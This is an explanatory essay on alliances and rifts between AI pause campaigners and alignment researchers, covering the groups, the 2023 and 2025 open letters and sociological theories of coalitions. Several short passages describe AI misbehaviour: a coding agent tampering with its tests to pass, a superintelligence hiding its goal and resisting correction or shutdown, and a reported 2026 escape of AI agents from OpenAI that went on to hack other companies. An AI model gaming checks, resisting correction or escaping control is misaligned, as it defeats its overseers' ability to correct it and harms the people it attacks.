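# Alliances and divisions between AI pause advocates and alignment researchers

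## Who are the pause advocates and the alignment researchers?

Pause advocates are campaigners who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, at least temporarily. Alignment researchers are scientists and engineers who try to make such systems safe. Both groups grew out of the worry that AI more capable than people could escape human control, and a fair number of people belong to both. Since 2023, members of the two groups have signed some of the same statements and spoken at some of the same events, but they have also declined to sign each other's petitions and occasionally cut each other off in public. Some of the distance between them comes from technical judgements about how hard the safety problem is, and some may come from politics, employers and dislike of each other's manners.

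### What alignment research is

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This makes alignment difficult, because a model with good scores may have learned something other than the intended goal. For example, if developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent might learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, and the developers cannot tell which from the score alone. Alignment researchers work on better training methods, ways of reading a model's internal workings, and tests and safeguards for cases where training goes wrong.

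Such failures have already happened outside the laboratory. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents escaped control inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. People could still switch those agents off. The larger fear is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running and its goal stays the same, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would tend to hide that goal and resist correction. Engineers usually learn from failures and try again, but there might be nobody able to do so after a failure of this kind.

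Nobody knows how likely that is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told PauseAI (2026) that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies build superintelligence. This is his summary of expert opinion, not a survey result, and many alignment researchers would give a lower number.

### Pause, ban, conditional pause and pacing

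A pause is a halt to training more capable general AI systems, usually proposed as international and lasting until safety is shown. PauseAI (2024) proposed that, without a guarantee of safety, nobody could train a general system that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Developers could still build narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

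PauseAI later dropped the GPT-4 benchmark, and its condition for ending the pause seems to have changed too. In 2024 the group wanted training paused until safety could be guaranteed, and permanently if alignment proved unsolvable. PauseAI Global (2026) asks for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and denies wanting a permanent stop. This newer condition can be met through diplomacy, even if researchers are never able to guarantee safety.

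A ban on superintelligence would make it illegal to build superintelligence but allow other AI development. A company could keep selling and improving a coding assistant, but could not build a system that surpasses people at nearly everything. Definitions of superintelligence vary. ControlAI, a campaign group, describes it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, sets a much lower threshold. It covers any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running.

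A conditional pause is a commitment or rule to stop only if a model crosses a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has drafted a treaty of this kind. Governments would set a threshold of computing power above which they regulate development, and a network of public AI safety institutes would audit the models, the developers' information security and their management. The Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains that the institutes could order a halt once they judged the risks, including loss of control, unacceptable. Developers could continue only if their models passed the audits. PauseAI would instead forbid training by default until someone shows it to be safe.

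Pacing is the loosest of these ideas. The word came into use in 2026 for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it. Company leaders committed to a version of the idea that September, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses their commitments. Pacing by itself forbids nothing in particular. A hypothetical agreement might bar a company from more than doubling the computing power of its largest training run in any one year, but the company could still train a stronger model every year. This vagueness makes pacing easy to support but hard to enforce. When world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute but wanted practical solutions to follow.

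### The campaigning groups

**The Future of Life Institute** (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. Five people founded it in March 2014, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. FLI organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Its staff lobby governments, grade AI companies on safety and give grants. In 2015, eight years before the pause letter, it paid out about $7 million to 37 safety research projects.

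The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start **PauseAI** in Utrecht in May 2023. It is a federation of local groups and national chapters whose members hold legal demonstrations, write to politicians and press for a treaty. Meindertsma's successor as chief executive, Maxime Fournes, had worked as a machine learning engineer, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. The protests were tiny at first, but by November 2026 the British chapter could draw hundreds of people in London, Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported.

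**PauseAI US** is separate from the international PauseAI. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare, registered it in California in January 2024 and runs it. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she says it aims for an international treaty to pause frontier development until there is representative oversight and further work can proceed safely. The group does grassroots lobbying and reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers. In 2026 the international PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of the American group's leadership.

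**Stop AI** wants a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at all tasks, and uses civil disobedience such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them break the law.

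**ControlAI** started in 2023 and grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy. It briefs politicians and journalists rather than holding demonstrations. It wants superintelligence prohibited worldwide, and its head, Andrea Miotti (2026), argued for this in *Time* in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. By its own count, ControlAI has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries and won the support of over 100 in Britain.

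**The Machine Intelligence Research Institute** (MIRI) was a research institute for most of its history before it turned to campaigning. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and its researchers worked on the mathematics of alignment long before most of the field existed. They came to believe that the research would not succeed in time, and MIRI now focuses on persuading governments to stop advanced AI development. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's technical governance team has drafted an international agreement to go with it. Abecassis, writing for that team, describes limits on the scale of AI training and on certain kinds of AI research, and the research limits go further than most pause proposals.

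### The researchers

Many alignment researchers work for frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety teams. These researchers can study models that outsiders never see, and the company that makes those models pays their salaries.

Outside the companies there are independent groups, mostly nonprofits. Redwood Research designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned, METR measures what AI agents can do, and FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety do technical research as well as convening and public work. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, instead focuses mainly on forecasting. Its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a race to superintelligence with two alternative endings, one of which depends on a slowdown.

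University researchers can speak more freely about the industry than company staff can, and some do. Russell endorses ControlAI's campaign. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who works on AI safety, has founded the organisation Evitable to inform and organise the public about the risks.

The two groups overlap, and MIRI is only the clearest example. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British chapter, was doing a doctorate in AI safety at Oxford when Transformer profiled him. Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, was one of FLI's five founders. Steven Adler, who spent four years working on safety at OpenAI, now publicly supports ControlAI, as does Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised the AI company xAI. Hendrycks's center is collecting signatures for a "global slowdown through international agreements" via Team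 Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign fronted by popular video creators.

Some campaigners think alignment research can be useful. Elmore, among the harshest critics of researchers at AI companies, wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she expects meaningful technical safety work to come only after a pause. (EA is effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much of the field.) On this view, the research is needed but is being done too early. A company researcher would answer that the most informative experiments need the most capable models, and that waiting for a pause that may never come means doing nothing in the meantime.

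### What counts as evidence of a coalition line

A coalition line is the point at which a group stops endorsing, funding, citing or appearing beside another group. Groups seldom announce where they draw this line, so outsiders must infer it from signatures, refusals, disavowals, citations, shared staff and money, each of which can mislead.

People who sign a public statement are willing to be associated with it and its other signatories, but they may not agree with every line. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, signed the 2023 pause letter while saying that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Signatories' motives are harder to infer when a text is long. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration covers a superintelligence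 ban, safety testing and executive liability, and it is impossible to tell from the signatures alone which of these led the union or the Christian group to sign.

A missing signature is much weaker evidence. People may not sign because they disagree, fear their employer, or were never asked. At least one OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, signed the 2025 statement, so working at a frontier company did not rule out signing, but this does not explain why others there did not. When almost no one at a company signs, that suggests the company matters, but it does not show whether employees were afraid to sign or joined the company because they already disagreed.

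A refusal to sign is much better evidence of someone's position when they give reasons. Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, but anyone counting signatures would have grouped him with the opponents of a pause.

Disavowals, public statements that a person, group or act does not represent the speaker's side, are the clearest sign of a division but a less reliable guide to its cause. PauseAI broke with PauseAI US in 2026, though both want an international pause. PauseAI's stated reason was that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to nonviolence. Within hours or days, its motive was in dispute in the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties, then added that he did not endorse all of its reasoning.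 Another commenter suspected that PauseAI was anxious not to upset big funders.

A citation shows that an author knows of a piece of work and thinks it relevant. The Existential Risk Observatory's treaty paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), lists PauseAI's proposal in a footnote beside academic and think-tank papers but recommends something milder, so it recognises the proposal without endorsing it. The absence of a citation may only mean that an author did not consider a campaign website a scholarly source. Acknowledgements need the same care. The Observatory thanked Krueger for his insights but noted that his views might differ from the paper's.

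Shared staff and platforms show that groups are in contact, but not necessarily that they agree. FAR.AI, a research group, published a talk by MIRI's Aaron Scher (2025), *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, because it was willing to hear the case for a proposed treaty, which doesn't mean it wanted the treaty. People can also move between groups because they disagree, as Stop AI's founders did when they left PauseAI.

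A regular grant is good evidence, and better evidence than a signature, that a funder wants a group's work to continue, but the funder may not share the group's views. For example, FLI funds the publisher of the newsletter Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the big safety philanthropy that ControlAI criticises at length. The absence of a grant is even harder to interpret. Elmore pointed out in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many charitable funders exclude political organisations. A funder with such a rule will turn down a pause campaign even if its staff privately hope the campaign succeeds.

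## How do social movements decide who belongs?

Signatures, refusals and grants show roughly where groups draw a coalition line, but not why. Sociologists have studied this question in other groups for decades. Some studied scientists defending their profession, others studied quarrels among activists, and others asked why organisations join forces. Their answers lead to different predictions about which pause advocates and alignment researchers will get along.

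### Boundary work among scientists

Boundary work is what people say and do to mark who belongs to their group. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, applied the term to scientists. Philosophers had failed to find a feature that reliably separates science from everything else. People still separate them every day, for example when a school teaches chemistry but not alchemy, so Gieryn asked how scientists do it in public and what they gain.

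One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, who lectured on science in Victorian London and wanted more public money and more university places for it. The clergy had great influence over education, and engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs without much obvious help from scientists. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observable facts when he argued against the clergy. When he argued against the engineers, he described it as theoretical, and worth having as culture even if nobody profited from it. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith for choosing the description that worked better against each rival, because science is both practical and theoretical.

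In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists and anatomists disagreed over who could be called a scientist. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. George Combe, their best-known advocate in the city, told audiences to check this by their own observations, while the anatomists replied that only trained specialists could judge. The anatomists won. Combe failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without letting Combe into the profession, which shows that a profession can borrow from people it refuses to recognise.

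The third case is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. Officials feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and they wanted tighter controls on what scientists could publish. The panel answered that basic research at universities had contributed very little to the leaks of technology and should stay free of restrictions. Elsewhere in the report, the panel defended spending on basic research because new technology depends on it.

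Gieryn concluded that professionals do boundary work when they want to extend their authority, shut out rivals, or avoid blame and outside control. A safety researcher at a frontier AI company might tell a protester that studying a model is quite separate from deciding to release it, then tell an executive that the same study will improve the product. Campaigners can do boundary work too. Some critics accuse company researchers of safety-washing, or doing work that serves mainly to make the company's AI development look responsible. This accusation puts those researchers outside "real" safety work, much as the anatomists put Combe outside science. A claim can still be correct when the person making it benefits, as when the anatomists, who had professional reasons to exclude phrenology, were right that it was wrong.

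### Shared identity and public expulsion

Taylor and Whittier (1992) studied lesbian feminists in the United States from the early 1970s and asked how they came to think of themselves as a "we". Taylor and Whittier argued that members of a movement do this by drawing boundaries between themselves and the dominant group, developing a common understanding of their situation, and expressing who they are through everyday acts. Lesbian feminists founded their own bookshops, publishers and festivals, and stressed how women differed from men. By the time Ghaziani (2011) reviewed this research, it was conventional wisdom that people become a more solid "us" by opposing a "them". For a pause campaign, the obvious "them" is the frontier companies, which makes it difficult to place a friendly researcher who works for one.

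Movements also draw boundaries among their own members. In *Messages of Exclusion*, Joshua Gamson (1997) compared two expulsions from 1991 to 1994. The International Lesbian and Gay Association expelled the North American Man/Boy Love Association, which campaigned against age-of-consent laws, and the Michigan Womyn's Music Festival excluded transgender women. In both disputes, the public exclusions did not match who actually took part. Gamson concluded that such disputes are best understood as public communications. The people doing the expelling are telling an audience what their movement is, and what they say depends heavily on who is listening. The lesbian and gay association's audience included the United Nations, where it had recently gained consultative status, and American politicians, who were threatening the UN's funding because of the man/boy group's membership.

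Anyone studying a disavowal should therefore ask who was watching as well as what the two sides disagreed about. Pressure to disavow is probably greatest when a radical flank, the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics, is in the news. A disavowal made with an audience in mind can still be sincere. PauseAI may have been thinking of funders when it broke with PauseAI US and still have meant the reasons it gave.

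### Frame disputes

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that draws attention to some parts of it and connects them into a story. The idea is especially common in sociology, which Benford and Snow (2000) attribute to a 1974 book by Erving Goffman. A frame dispute is a quarrel within a movement over what the problem is, what to do about it, or how to present it. Robert Benford distinguished these three kinds in a 1993 study of the American nuclear disarmament movement, much of which wanted a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

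Diagnostic disputes are about what is wrong. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, describes one among nuclear freeze groups in Austin, Texas, in the 1980s. Some activists wanted to focus on the underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, and others on the policies and politicians driving it. People worried about AI could divide in a similar way. More research is an obvious response if the main problem is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but it may not help much if the main problem is that companies are racing each other.

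Activists who agree about the problem can still disagree about the remedy, which is called a prognostic dispute. Some disarmament campaigners wanted a freeze by both superpowers, while others wanted their own government to disarm whether or not its rival did. The AI equivalent is the argument over a unilateral pause, a halt by one company or country while its rivals continue. According to *The Role of Ideas*, some American organisations opposed to the death penalty go to court to stop individual executions, while others work to abolish the penalty altogether.

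The last kind, which Benford called a frame resonance dispute, is about presentation. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze referendum in California had to choose between a broad message and a popular one. Their first draft would also have moved money from nuclear weapons programmes to "human needs". When polls showed that it would lose, they cut it to the weapons freeze alone, and it passed. This was sensible if the aim was to win, but a campaigner who had joined for the social spending could reasonably have felt cheated. AI campaigners face a similar choice when they decide whether to talk about human extinction or about jobs and children's chatbots.

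In all these disputes, as Hardnack (2019) points out, activists may be trying to persuade their allies and potential supporters rather than their opponents. That may be why people who agree about so much spend so long arguing with each other. Each side could plausibly win over the other's followers but has little hope of converting people who want faster AI.

Benford found that frame disputes could harm a movement by splitting it into factions, but could also help it by drawing the members of each faction closer together. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of research on alliances, describes a formal anti-war coalition in the Netherlands that argued so much over strategy and framing that it had trouble mobilising people.

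This idea is easy to overuse. After any split, an observer can find some difference in how the two sides talked and blame the split on it. Benford (1997) himself criticised framing researchers for neglecting systematic empirical studies. One safeguard is to decide in advance what evidence would count against an explanation.

### What makes coalitions form and last

Van Dyke and Amos define a coalition as a collaboration in which separate organisations pool resources to pursue shared goals. It might last for one march or for decades. Their review identifies five things that help coalitions form: prior ties, shared ideology, resources, organisational structure, and threats or opportunities in the wider political environment.

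**Prior ties** often depend on a few individuals. When American groups formed the Win Without War coalition against the invasion of Iraq, past collaborations and the social connections of five activists explained which organisations joined. By contrast, feminist organisations in Berlin never joined a strike by day-care workers, although they might have been expected to sympathise, because nobody inside them made the strikers' case.

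**Shared ideology** is sometimes enough to produce a coalition, but other disagreements can keep groups with the same goals apart. One environmental group stayed out of a coalition whose aims it shared because its members saw activism as an individual project rather than a community one. Other groups have cooperated with very little ideology in common. In the late nineteenth century, American farmers, temperance campaigners and a consumers' league all campaigned for clean food. The farmers feared big business in the East, the temperance women thought impure food led to drinking, and the league thought women had a duty to protect the household. Van Dyke and Amos reconcile these findings by looking at how closely the partners work together. Groups can form a casual alliance without agreeing on much, but they need to agree on more if they attend the same meetings and plan joint events. On this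 account, it is unsurprising that a teachers' union and a Christian group signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside PauseAI, but a five-year joint campaign would be much more surprising.

**Resources** can encourage or discourage coalitions. Groups join coalitions to get money, skills or contacts they lack, but coalitions also take time and money to run, so they are less likely when everyone is short of both. Weaker groups may also change their message to attract stronger partners. The Ogoni people of Nigeria wanted indigenous rights and autonomy above all, but emphasised pollution and economic exploitation instead to win the support of international groups such as Greenpeace. A small pause group that depended on a much richer partner might moderate its demands in the same way.

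Organisational structure also affects how easily groups cooperate. Groups with broad goals, professional leaders and a clear division of labour find it easier, since they can send one person to a meeting to speak for them. Groups that make every decision together often struggle to work with others.

In *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement*, Staggenborg (1986) found that American abortion-rights groups worked together despite real differences when they faced a common threat, such as cuts to public funding of abortions for poorer women, or when states loosened their abortion laws and there was a chance to win more. This was partly because supporters give more when victory or defeat looks close, so the groups have less need to compete for donations. Staggenborg also observed that ideological differences get worse when groups have few members in common, because nobody is there to clear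 up misunderstandings.

*Mechanisms of Coalition Formation* (2023), also about the abortion-rights movement, suggests another way that opportunities produce alliances. When an organisation moves into a new political arena, it looks for a partner with the resources it needs there but lacks. If this holds for AI, MIRI should have wanted partners with political experience when it turned from mathematics to persuading governments. Campaigners who brief lawmakers should likewise want partners who can answer technical questions.

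Trust and commitment help to keep a coalition going, but Van Dyke and Amos describe several coalitions that failed when circumstances changed. A labour and environmental network in Wisconsin lasted ten years, then collapsed partly because the unions could no longer provide staff and other support. An American anti-war coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, since many of its members had seen Republican leadership as the problem. Feminists for Life may be the most relevant case. The group opposed abortion but had worked with other feminist organisations on equal rights and domestic violence, at a time when they seldom discussed abortion. After the Supreme Court established a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, the issue became so prominent among feminists that the group had trouble finding partners.

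### Predictions about pause advocates and alignment researchers

If beliefs decide alliances, people with similar beliefs about AI should ally wherever they work. For example, an Anthropic researcher and a PauseAI volunteer who both put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent should be about equally willing to sign a given statement, provided they also agree on whether alignment can be solved in time and whether governments can slow development. A fair test would compare people who agree on all three questions but have different employers.

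If resources decide which side people take, their employer and funder should predict their side better than their stated beliefs do. People who change jobs are especially informative. If researchers leave a company and soon start signing pause statements, while describing the danger as they did before, the job probably kept them from signing earlier. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, might be an example, but only if Adler already favoured a ban while working there. Similarly, researchers who depend on a cautious funder should say less about a pause than equally worried researchers who do not.

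If prior ties matter most, alignment researchers should be friendlier to MIRI than to PauseAI, because MIRI's staff have known them for much longer, even though its proposals are at least as strict. If researchers object mainly to the demand for a halt, they should keep away from both groups. But a preference for MIRI would also fit a dislike of street protest, because MIRI does not rely on demonstrations. To separate these explanations, it would help to know how researchers treat groups that ask for a ban but never march, such as ControlAI, and whether people who refuse to attend a protest will sign a plainly worded statement with the same demand.

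Gamson's work suggests looking at when groups disavow each other. If they do it mainly to protect their reputations, they should do it when journalists, lawmakers or funders are paying attention, and some should keep cooperating quietly afterwards. A group that cuts off all contact over a quarrel few outsiders have noticed is more likely acting on principle or out of personal dislike.

Threats should bring pause advocates and alignment researchers together, so the two groups should have grown closer after the OpenAI agents' escape in 2026. But people in different jobs may not feel threatened by the same things. A bill banning superintelligence is an opportunity for a campaigner, but it may threaten the job of a frontier company employee who is just as afraid of superintelligence. If this is what divides them, company researchers should move towards the campaigners' view of how serious the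 danger is, but much less towards their view of what the law should forbid. The experience of Feminists for Life suggests that as a pause becomes a serious political possibility, people who could once avoid the question have to take a side, which may break up some alliances.

These explanations will often be hard to tell apart, because beliefs, jobs and friendships go together. After a few years at Anthropic, even a researcher who joined with doubts will have heard many good arguments from colleagues that alignment is solvable. The exceptions are therefore more useful than the averages. They include company employees who sign anyway, as Leo Gao of OpenAI did in 2025, and independent researchers who take no money from the companies but still refuse to sign.

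### Where the comparison breaks down

Many alignment researchers see themselves as computer scientists with an unusually important problem, not as part of a movement. The lesbian feminists in Taylor and Whittier's study had embraced a shared identity, but a researcher who ignores a PauseAI petition may not be defecting from anything. Gieryn's account of professionals guarding their authority probably fits these researchers better. Calling every refusal a split is also misleading, because it assumes the two sides were once together.

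Some alignment researchers work for the firms that pause campaigners are protesting against. This is unusual but has precedents. Union members allied with environmentalists may depend on polluting industries for their wages, and many of the feminists on one American picket line in December 1967 were upper-level employees of the federal government. So people can work for an institution and still belong to a movement that opposes some of what it does. But those feminists wanted the government to treat women better, not to close down their own work. A pause would halt a frontier company's main business, which is also the reason its safety team exists.

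Differences in scale also make coalition research harder to apply to AI groups. Most of that research is about organisations that share staff, money and plans, while much of the evidence on AI consists of individual signatures, which take a minute to give. The AI groups are also few and small. Five activists did much to determine who joined a national anti-war coalition, so one friendship or grudge could easily decide whether two AI groups work together, and no general theory would predict that.

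## Who signed the open letters of 2023 and 2025, and who refused?

Between March 2023 and October 2025, two nonprofits published three short texts about the dangers of AI and collected signatures for them. The first called for a six-month pause, the second made no specific demand, and the third called for a ban on superintelligence. Many people signed one and refused another, so the three lists are more informative together.

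### The three texts and their signatories

In an open letter on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The pause would have affected only the few companies able to train such models, and FLI didn't ask anyone to stop using or selling existing AI. FLI also asked for public funding of technical AI safety research, so alignment researchers stood to gain from the letter.

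*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the 2023 letter collected over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. Later accounts put the number at more than 30,000, perhaps because FLI removed names it could not verify. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, signed, as did Stuart Russell, the physicist John Hopfield, and Elon Musk. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI also signed, despite his doubts about a six-month pause.

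Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign, and complained that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Some people who were much more worried than Altman also refused. Yudkowsky wanted far more than a six-month pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the letter deeply flawed but was glad at first that it existed, which he later decided had been a mistake. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he complains that people have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as though all of them had wanted that pause. AI ethics scholars such as Timnit Gebru objected that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

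On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement whose signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers on that scale such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman signed, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. So did the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The Center concentrated on well-known people, such as the philosopher David Chalmers and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, so comparing the length of its list with FLI's is not very informative.

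Anyone could agree with that sentence and go on building frontier models. A policymaker pointed out to a campaigner that it leaves unclear whether experts want countries to cooperate on preventing superintelligence. Someone could also read it as a request for more research funding.

FLI published its second text, the Superintelligence Statement, on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed at launch. The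 public could also sign, and Mowshowitz counted 32,214 names later that month.

Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI. The other signatories were politically much more varied than in 2023. They included Steve Bannon, who had advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama. Nolan (2025) quotes the actor Stephen Fry in *Fortune* as calling superintelligence "a frontier too far". Nate Soares, head of the former alignment institute MIRI, would have written a different text but signed because he did not want to quarrel over small differences. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, signed what he considered basically common sense. Holly Elmore, a street campaigner at PauseAI US, signed as well. It was unusual for people from these three backgrounds to support the same demand.

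None of the heads of the frontier companies signed the 2025 letter, although Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wrote that he had personally invited the chief executive of every American one. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had publicly endorsed the campaigners' description of the danger in 2023 (the "diagnosis", in the language of frame disputes), but they did not endorse the legal remedy proposed in 2025 (the "prognosis").

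*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei are already close to the statement's position, since Musk and Hassabis have both said that they would slow down if they could, and Amodei has wished for more time. They might answer that wanting a slowdown everyone joins is different from wanting a ban with no agreed way to enforce it. The post replies that their certainty that coordination can never happen is very convenient for people who run AI companies.

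Musk signed the 2023 pause letter a few months before announcing his own AI company, xAI, and did not sign the 2025 letter, when he was running it. One would expect this if employers and money decide which side people take, but the two letters asked for different things. Signing in 2023 may also have suited his interests, because a pause would have held back the companies he was about to compete with.

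### Why early signatories signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public, and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 people, and others filled in online forms. The contributors lived on five continents and included retired professors, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

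Almost none of these signatories had much hope of getting a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

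The signatories mainly wanted to get the attention of companies, governments or the public. Peter Reiner, who teaches in a psychiatry department, thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious, since no firm wants to be the only one to slow down. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would not make a difference but regulators would. Baeza-Yates saw that the famous names on the list would help get the public to notice.

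Most of the signatories in the study did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe, and were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. They also disagreed about what should happen next. One signatory, Perilli, wanted OpenAI only to let outsiders examine its training data and methods, not to stop what it was doing. Another, the software researcher James Koppel, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, because even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction would be too high.

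The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who agreed. FLI had also approached hundreds of early signatories personally, unlike most of the tens of thousands who signed later. Few of those interviewed worked on alignment. The study therefore shows that some prominent signatories did not want a pause, but it is not a good guide to how many did.

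The main finding is also easy to misread, because someone can support a pause without expecting one. Reiner, for example, thought that stepping back to let everyone breathe would be "a particularly wise decision", but he did not expect it to happen. Struckman and Kupiec recognised the difference and asked separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this, and that he signed because on average it matched what he believed. If others sign the same way, signatures are a poor measure of how close someone is to the campaigners. Vardi signed a letter he mostly disagreed with, while Yudkowsky, who wanted a much longer halt, did not sign it. Shorter texts give signers less to disagree with, but they create another problem when their wording is vague.

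### Tegmark's two camps

Soon after the Superintelligence Statement came out, Tegmark argued in an online essay that people in AI safety had increasingly divided into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B does not want anyone to race, because its members think the likely results include extinction, tyranny and loss of control over AI.

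Tegmark thought the 2023 extinction statement had hidden this division, because both camps signed it, and that the 2025 statement "conveniently separates the two groups". In his account, Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and self-regulation by companies, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which nobody may sell until independent experts have judged them safe. Superintelligence would be illegal under such standards until a developer could meet them, which might never happen.

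Tegmark's best evidence is that no American frontier chief executive accepted his invitation. This is good evidence about the chief executives but weaker evidence about the researchers who work for them, and Tegmark warned against assuming that company money decides which camp a person is in. An employee of one leading company had told him that he would have signed but feared for his career. Tegmark offered to let such people promise to sign if enough of their colleagues did the same, with each person choosing how many was enough.

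An OpenAI employee who replied to the essay did not think this fear was justified. He disagreed with the statement and would not sign it, but he encouraged any colleague who wanted to sign. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody had suffered for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. His assurance carries some weight because he was defending people he disagreed with, but it came from a colleague, not management, and covered only OpenAI. The fear Tegmark's contact felt could have been sincere but unfounded.

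### Objections to the two camps and to the statement

Several readers thought Tegmark had left out their position. One was annoyed that Tegmark and others did not seem to understand it. He wanted people to try for "great global coordination" while also investing in safety in case the race continued, and he thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. He does not fit in Camp A, because he does not think racing is good. But he would let a developer such as Anthropic keep building while its rivals did, which many in Camp B consider racing. He objects to a unilateral pause, which the 2025 statement does not ask for.

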